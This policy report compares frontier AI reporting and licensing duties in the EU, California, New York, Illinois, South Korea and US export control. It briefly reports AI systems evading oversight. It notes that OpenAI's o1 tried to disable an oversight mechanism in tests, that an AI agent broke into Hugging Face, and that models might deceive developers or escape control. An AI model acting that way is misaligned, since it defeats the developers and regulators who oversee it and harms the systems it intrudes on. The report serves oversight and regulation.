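# Reporting and licensing duties for frontier AI developers: how they are enforced in different jurisdictions

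## What reporting and licensing duties are, and where they apply

Reporting and licensing duties for frontier AI are legal obligations on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell a government that a new model exists, what the safety tests showed, or that something has gone wrong. Under a licensing duty, it must get permission before doing certain things with a model, such as sending a copy abroad. Most of these laws are very new. California's took effect in January 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's in August 2026, and those of New York and Illinois start in January 2027. Nearly all of them are reporting laws. Licensing duties come mostly from export control, a much older body of law that restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, though China's filing procedure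 for public AI services also works much like a licence.

### Why governments ask developers for information

The company that trains a large model has information about it that outsiders cannot see. It knows when the training run started and how much computing power the run used. Its safety staff test whether the model can help someone break into a network or make a pathogen more dangerous, often well before the public has heard of the model. If the model misbehaves while the company's employees are using it, the only record may be in the company's logs.

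*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early proposal for a reporting scheme, described an "information deficit" between industry and government. It proposed that developers report on development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Information on development and deployment would go only to government, and the rest would also go to other developers and independent experts.

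The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclose to the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, gives the low average scores of 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These scores are a rough guide at best, because they predate California's law and rest on reports that the developers themselves submitted.

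Developers publish a good deal voluntarily. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that its o1 model tried to switch off an oversight mechanism in 5% of the tests that gave it reason to expect monitoring and a shutdown, though the company could have left the figure out. In the opening findings of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, California's legislature wrote that some developers' reports are too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public, and that the remedy is "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

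Bommasani and colleagues write that a government could use the reported information to check AI products it buys, design better rules, and direct its limited enforcement staff to the right companies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that writing rules too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. On this view, a law that mainly produces evidence lets a government act before the right rule is clear, partly to prepare for later rules.

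Accidents are the hardest case. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in July 2026 an AI agent (a program in which a model takes actions as well as answering questions) running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. Hugging Face could in principle raise the alarm, but there may be no outside victim to do so when a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 makes such deception reportable even if nobody is harmed, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

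### Frontier models, computation, weights and remote access

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators mostly use a stand-in, the amount of computation that went into training. During training, computers feed the model huge quantities of text and other data in small pieces called tokens, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that its predictions improve. All of this is arithmetic, and one can count it. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. For a model that uses all of its internal numbers on every token, a standard approximation is:

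training computation ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of internal numbers in the model and D is the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion internal numbers and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP to train, which is the threshold in California and New York. The EU's threshold is one-tenth of that. Lawmakers like this measure largely because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Outsiders who don't know N and D can only guess, so even determining whether a law applies depends on information that the developer holds.

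Jurisdictions use different terms for the models they regulate. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" solely by the amount of computation used to train it, counting both the original run and later training by the same developer. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that models above its compute threshold belong in that class, though the threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act*.

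A model's weights are the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further to remove its safeguards. Most customers have only remote access. They type into a web page, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return only the answer. This lets the developer refuse a customer, watch for misuse or withdraw the model, none of which it can do once the weights are on somebody else's machine.

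Reporting laws can cover both routes fairly easily. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Export law has had more difficulty because it was developed for items that cross borders, and under remote access the sensitive item stays where it is. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS departed from that advice in a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule concerns the hardware on which models run and does not settle when access to a model amounts to an export.

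### Three kinds of duty

Notification and disclosure duties arise in the ordinary course of business. A notification can be a single fact, such as that a model has crossed the legal threshold. Disclosure requires substantive information. In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. It must also regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

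Incident reporting duties are triggered by an event and have a time limit. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* says the EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These reports are much harder to schedule or prepare than a notification, and the company has to write them when the stakes for it are likely to be highest and it is likely to know least about what happened.

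Licensing makes an act unlawful until an official approves it. The clearest attempt to apply this to models came in January 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS later said it would not enforce and has now rescinded. BIS can still tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence for specific items, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

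### How a duty becomes enforceable

A reporting or licensing duty can bind an unwilling company only if it has a legal trigger, a filing or application, some check on whether the filing is true and complete, and a sanction. The EU's notification duty has all four.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to file a notice within two weeks of its model meeting the computation threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information that shows the threshold has been met. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the provider does not file, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model.

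For this check, the Commission can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model directly. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as designed to escalate, ending with orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural regulation of July 2026, allows access during an evaluation to extend to source code, weights, and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require providers to turn off logging so that they cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

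The European Commission's *Article 101* provides for fines for breaching the main duties, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and for refusing access. If only breaches of the main duties carried a fine, a developer with something to hide would do better to block a check than to submit to it.

California's law is weaker on the content and verification of disclosures. It is clear enough about what triggers the duties and what developers must file, and Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives. But before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and the bill sets no particular standard for what the disclosures must contain, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis *SB 53* (2025). The law relies instead on a ban on materially false or misleading statements, with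 an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and on protection for employees who report violations. Developers may redact what they publish, though they must keep the full version for five years. These provisions help state lawyers act on a false statement once it is discovered more than they help anyone discover it, and a company that writes a vague framework will be hard to catch breaking it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that transparency often needs separate verification before it produces accountability.

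Export licensing follows the same steps and leaves much of the checking to the exporter. Under the November 2026 chip rule, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) summarises, a company needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that sells more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms, among others. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the company must keep records of how the data centre vets its customers. If the data centre will not supply this information, its refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

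### Acting unless stopped, or waiting until allowed

The more fundamental difference between reporting and licensing is that a developer who needs a licence must wait if the government does nothing, while one who only has to report can go ahead. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to publish its report on a new model before or at the same time as the release, but no official has to read the report first.

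EU law has a reporting duty, but the July 2026 regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market by interim order before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, there must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the act. Because the Commission has to notice the problem and assemble a case before it can block a model, a staff shortage lets models through, whereas under a licence it would delay them.

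Reporting and licensing duties also differ in what an authority must prove. To punish a false report, it must show what the developer knew and left out, which is the information it lacked to begin with. It can punish an unlicensed export without showing that the developer hid anything about the model's dangers, but it still has to discover the export, which can be hard because model weights are just a file.

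The case for licences is strongest where an act cannot be undone. If a regulator orders a developer to withdraw a model offered through an API, the developer can do so the same day. But a regulator cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or that a foreign company has copied, so a power to intervene afterwards is of little use in those cases. However, a licence requirement delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it requires an agency that can tell them apart. Bommasani and colleagues pointed in 2025 to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Without a reliable test, it is hard to see what an official would base a licensing decision on. Reporting duties have the same problem, though a poor report does not by itself stop a release.

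### The regimes in December 2026

| Jurisdiction | Legal instrument | Status | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Notification and disclosure; incident reporting |
| California | SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure; incident reporting |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027 | Notification and disclosure; incident reporting |
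| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Disclosure and reporting, with a yearly outside audit |
| United States (federal) | Export Administration Regulations | In force for advanced chips; no general control on model weights | Licensing |
| China | Measures on generative AI services; export control rules | Filing rules in force since August 2023; new AI export controls in draft | Filing before public release; export licensing |
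| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |

The EU entry covers only the AI Office's work on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the same act for most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The federal entry is narrow because the United States has no general reporting law for frontier models. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, observed in November 2026 that the administration had largely favoured voluntary safeguards, and that bipartisan bills on audits, incident reports and evaluation before release had not yet become law. California, New York and Illinois have partly filled this gap with their own laws, but lawyers disagree about how consistent those laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the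 three laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. A summary of New York's act on Mondaq (2026) also stresses its differences from California's law, especially its much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

New York adopted California's computation and revenue thresholds and much of its wording, so a developer covered by one law will generally be covered by the other. The deadlines and the audit requirement differ, but a company can follow the strictest version of each everywhere. For the few firms large enough to fall under all three laws, this is probably cheaper than complying with each separately.

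## Telling the government about training runs and new models

A computation threshold is used to classify models before anyone has tested them. If a training run exceeds the legal threshold, the developer must give the government a notice, a filing or a set of safety results, but smaller runs usually require no submission. Whether a developer must report therefore depends heavily on how it counts computation.

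### Estimating the size of a training run

In the standard approximation, 6 × parameters (the model's internal numbers) × training tokens, the 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

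6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but the model is not a "frontier model" in either state. It would have to be trained on nearly 42 trillion tokens to qualify as one.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware it used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an estimate that multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. By this method, 16,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half speed, would take about 53 days to train the example model. This method relies on the data centre's logs,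 while the other relies on records of the model's design, so a regulator with both sets of records could check one estimate against the other.

The formula covers only ordinary training, and developers do much else to improve a model. The guidelines set out what counts toward the total. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counts towards the EU threshold | Need not count |
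|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| Any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something |

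All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic, even though doing so makes training cheaper.

### The EU procedure

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and this triggers the notice required under Article 52.

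Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training computation before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week deadline for notice runs from then. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking computation throughout the model's life, because later training may take the model above the threshold. The notice is short, giving the amount of computation to two significant figures and explaining how the developer arrived at it.

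A provider that thinks its model is an exception must show in the notice that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The provider bears the burden of proof. Useful evidence includes benchmark results, which the provider may forecast if training is not finished, and details of the model's design and data. Safeguards do not help the provider's case because, on the Commission's reading, a model that needs safeguards against systemic risk still poses that risk, and putting them in place is one of the provider's resulting duties.

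The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Before rejecting it, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or the original information turns out to be misleading. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of the notice, so the example model would have a better case in late 2026 than in 2024, though the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

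The Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, or a model below the threshold. If the provider failed to notify, the Commission may also fine it, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so staying silent does not legally delay them. For a model below the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the act's scientific panel, and the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. Under Article 52, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

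This applies only to companies that place a model on the EU market. A model that a developer keeps for its own research is outside the definition. But internal use counts if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about five trillion tokens of further training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the test for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that becomes a provider this way must notify the Commission, but its documentation only has to cover the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few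 modifications are currently this large.

### The federal duty in the United States, 2023 to 2025

The United States had a federal version of this duty for about fifteen months. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, public health or safety. The companies were to report their current and planned training, how they protected it against intruders, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data.

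The order also required reports from anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Knowing where these clusters were would have given the government some idea of who could carry out a reportable training run, even if the developer filed nothing.

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, had long used the power to collect information to survey defence suppliers. Supporters of the order argued that advanced AI was now part of the industrial base that the act allows the government to study, and that companies had to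 provide information under the order but did not have to seek permission. Critics, many of them Republicans in Congress, replied that the act was meant for defence production and emergencies, and that a standing duty on companies that sold nothing to the military amounted to regulation without a vote in Congress.

The power to collect information is broad, and a survey of AI developers is similar to what BIS had done in other industries. But open-ended reporting on safety tests looks more like supervision than a study of industrial capacity. No court settled the dispute while the order was in force.

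In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

The rule never became final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and the reporting programme lost its basis. A president can end a duty that rests on an executive order at any time, which is a practical argument for statutes like those California and New York have since passed. Both states kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

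### New York's disclosure statement

New York's RAISE Act does not bring back the federal duty. From January 2027 it requires large frontier developers, those with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million, to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the statement must give:

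- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and its offices in New York;
- its significant owners, which for a private company means anyone who holds 5% or more, or did so in the past five years;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the authorities.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

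None of the required items concerns a training run. The office can ask for more, but as the statute stands, a company could file once and start three very large training runs the following month without having to file a new statement. The state learns from the filing which companies to watch and whom to call, and it learns about particular models from other reports.

Under New York's act, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement. This is weaker than a licence, because the act gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The civil penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The published list may do more than the penalty to make companies file, since customers and journalists can see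 who is missing.

### South Korea's threshold

South Korea uses the 10^26 threshold too, but the AI must also use state-of-the-art technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) reported that only a very limited set of models would qualify. The government believed in January 2026 that no existing model did, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*.

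Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires a developer that meets all three conditions to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life and to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must also submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, whereas the European Commission first receives a number.

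The ministry has drafted a notice with the details, and BSA, a software trade association, commented on it in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a company leave out computation that made no material contribution to performance, without defining "material contribution". The draft also places the full set of duties on any company whose substantial modification brings an AI within the rules.

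BSA objects that the company modifying the model may know nothing about the original training data or test results, while the original developer has no duties because its model was below the threshold. It asks the ministry to limit the modifier's duties to the risks of the modification, much as the EU limits a modifier's paperwork. BSA represents the companies that would bear these duties, but its objection is sound, because a modifier cannot assess training decisions it cannot see. The ministry set up a working group in March 2026, and BSA expects it to consider whether the threshold should still be based on computation.

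### How a capable model can stay below the threshold

Under the EU's counting rules, a developer can stay below the compute threshold by using distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a parent model with one trillion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the parent and kept private. Training the smaller model takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the parent's text adds about 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is half the EU threshold because the parent's own training does not count, even though the smaller model may have gained a good part of the parent's ability.

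Developers may fail to count computation done after the main training run. Much of it goes into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. New York's definition expressly includes this, and the EU counts it too. The simple formula leaves it out when applied only to the original training data, so a developer that relies on the formula may cross a threshold without noticing.

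The training total leaves out the computation used to run a model. A company can give a model longer to work on each problem, run many copies at once, or add software, called scaffolding, that lets it plan and use tools. The model may then do things it could not do before, although its training total has not changed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that a model below the threshold can pose a systemic risk because of its scaffolding or wide reach.

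Developers can also avoid compute thresholds by splitting up the training. This is fairly hard within one company, since the EU treats all later development as part of the same model and includes the training behind any merged weights, but it is easier between companies. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24, the resulting model has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The first company never reached the threshold, and the second used less than a third of the original computation, so under the guidelines' usual test neither has to notify. New York's definition covers later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it is unclear whether a second company must include the first company's run.

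Authorities start from the developer's own estimate of training compute. The EU guidelines accept an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and will not file. Developers also have discretion over which compute to exclude, because they decide which experiments improved the model and which only taught their staff something.

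The AI Office can demand documents to check such claims. It issued its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's list of their subjects includes safety, security, outside evaluation, monitoring, copyright and training data, but not computation counts.

### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. The European Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but defends using it mainly because a provider can estimate it fairly easily, even before there is a model to test. Most companies can see at once that they are far below the threshold and need not consider it further.

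Rules based on a compute threshold need a way to correct misclassifications. In the EU, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission can designate one below it. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve. South Korea's two extra conditions exclude harmless large models but do not bring in dangerous small ones. New York has no designation power, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP stays outside the act regardless of its capabilities unless the legislature changes the definition. The new office can recommend changes in its yearly reports, the first of which is due in 2028.

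ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an analysis by an American technology policy institute, calls compute thresholds "blunt" and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. A compute threshold may catch some ordinary models, but this does little harm if the developer only has to submit a notice with one number and a page of explanation, which takes a large company almost no effort. It matters more in the EU and South Korea, where the same number also helps decide who must carry out risk assessments for as long as the model is in use.

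## Handing over safety test results and risk assessments

Once a model is above the threshold, its developer must assess how dangerous it is and report the results. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state bills and foreign laws often include the same few measures, among them a written safety framework, publication of that framework, and a risk assessment for the model. The laws differ in how much of this officials receive. In the EU, the regulator gets a long confidential report and the public may get a summary. In California, developers publish the main documents and send the state a little more in private.

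### The EU's model report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The details are in the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted and which companies may sign to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed have the same duties under Article 55, but the act itself only requires them to document their evaluations and hand them over on request, so they have no fixed date for sending a report.

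A signatory starts by writing a framework that defines tiers for each main type of risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

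The Model Report is due by the day of release. In it, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin it allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. The provider also supplies all evaluation results relevant to the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method, and the steps it took to draw out the model's full abilities (known as elicitation), and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

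For each relevant evaluation, the provider attaches at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, five random examples have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and the provider must include any run that materially shaped its understanding of a risk. The small sample therefore matters mostly where the provider has overlooked something.

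The provider must update the report if its case for release materially weakens, for example after a serious incident or when new tools make the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed. The provider can send the first report up to 15 business days late if it has already sent an interim version with its reasons for release and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. A model could then be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

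### California's three documents and New York's changes

The framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53 covers ten topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased weights. With each new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report containing seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model.

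The third document goes to Cal OES in confidence. In the text AGORA reproduces, a large developer must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A developer that made no such assessment in a quarter apparently has nothing to send, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks. The act requires Cal OES to review incident reports but not these summaries.

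New York will require the same three documents. Under the act published by the New York State Senate, developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach it. A developer needs the new office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The office may also pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, while California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. The office can also make rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and could presumably use that power to define "in detail". California has not yet settled how detailed a framework should be, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues count this among the choices that will shape how its law works for years.

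| Document | Recipient | Timing | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework (signatories) | AI Office, unredacted; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | At least two weeks before release; reassessed at least yearly | Measurable risk tiers, with reasons |
| EU Model Report (signatories) | AI Office, with redactions only for national security law; public summary as above | By release; at least every six months for the most capable models | Full relevant results, methods and sample outputs |
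| California framework | Public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Description of the developer's approach |
| California transparency report | Public | At or before release | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments |
| California internal-use summary | Cal OES, confidential | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary |
| New York equivalents | Public, or the new office in confidence | As in California, but the office must agree to a different schedule for summaries | Framework "in detail"; otherwise as in California |

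### Risks before release

Most of these documents are due when a model goes on the market, and by then its developer may have been using it for months. Inside the company, the model may have access to source code, internal systems and the tools staff use to train its successor. It could evade its developer's control, or an intruder could steal it, before any customer uses it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI will eventually automate AI research entirely. If that happens, the public might never see a model's most consequential use.

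California's law requires less than the EU's in most respects, but it gives officials information about risk earlier. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in July. On the normal schedule, Cal OES would receive about two summaries covering the model before the developer published its transparency report. The AI Office would know about the training run from the earlier notice, and the Code bars signatories from continuing to develop or use a model whose risks they have not found acceptable. But the Model Report would not be due until July.

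### Holding developers to what they publish

In California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework or makes materially false statements about risk. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and then releases one without the test. The state's attorney general would have to prove what the developer wrote and that the test did not happen, but not that the model was dangerous, which could require a long argument between experts. Falsely reporting that the test had taken place would be a separate violation.

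Finding out that the test never happened is harder, because the law provides for little checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU's Code requires signatories to do some of this checking themselves. At least once a year, they must assess whether they have followed their framework and record any departures, with reasons.

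Making a framework binding also gives the developer a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of leading developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged Anthropic to replace qualitative risk thresholds with quantitative ones and to restore pause commitments it had loosened. It also urged OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Vague thresholds are hard to enforce, and a company does not breach its framework by using an override that the framework permits.

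Developers can also rewrite a framework. California and New York require a justification for any material change, and the Code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. None of them requires a list of every commitment that changed.

### How fully developers account for changes

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this rewriting a reader could detect. The study traces 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how strongly it binds the developer. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

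Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and developers left out 30% of them. For another 34%, they named the commitment or its general class but not the substance or direction of the change. On a strict measure, readers therefore could not identify 64% of the changes from these accounts. xAI published no account of the other four revisions.

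Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are included. Developers were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. On the strict measure, readers could not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with "historical rates", and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

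The duty to justify changes has not visibly helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had. Claude models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no other person coded the material independently. The models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the 30% figure.

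Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would satisfy this duty, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its main safety policy, though not for the largest. Its separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old versions online. The AI Office, by contrast, can compare versions itself because it receives each update from signatories.

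It is harder to establish whether any of these documents changes what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded in February that it was too early to assess the new laws' effects on risk management or actual harm.

### What a test result can leave out

California lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds. The EU's Code sets standards for both, but signatories still make most of the choices. A developer can pick tests it expects to go well or leave out a bad result, as some chemical companies did with their own toxicity studies.

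A summary may also omit how a developer reached its result. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, while one who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). The first tester could honestly report that the model did not complete the task, even though a malicious user could succeed by trying repeatedly. An official who reads only a summary may not know how many attempts the tester made, which tools the model had, or whether its safeguards were switched on. The Model Report should give the AI Office most of this information, but California's transparency report need not include it.

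Confidentiality makes it harder for anyone else to notice such gaps. Some of it is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker. California's legislature cited public safety in exempting the internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. Developers who redact published documents must describe and justify the cuts as far as secrecy allows, but the outside researchers best able to spot a badly designed test may still see only its conclusion.

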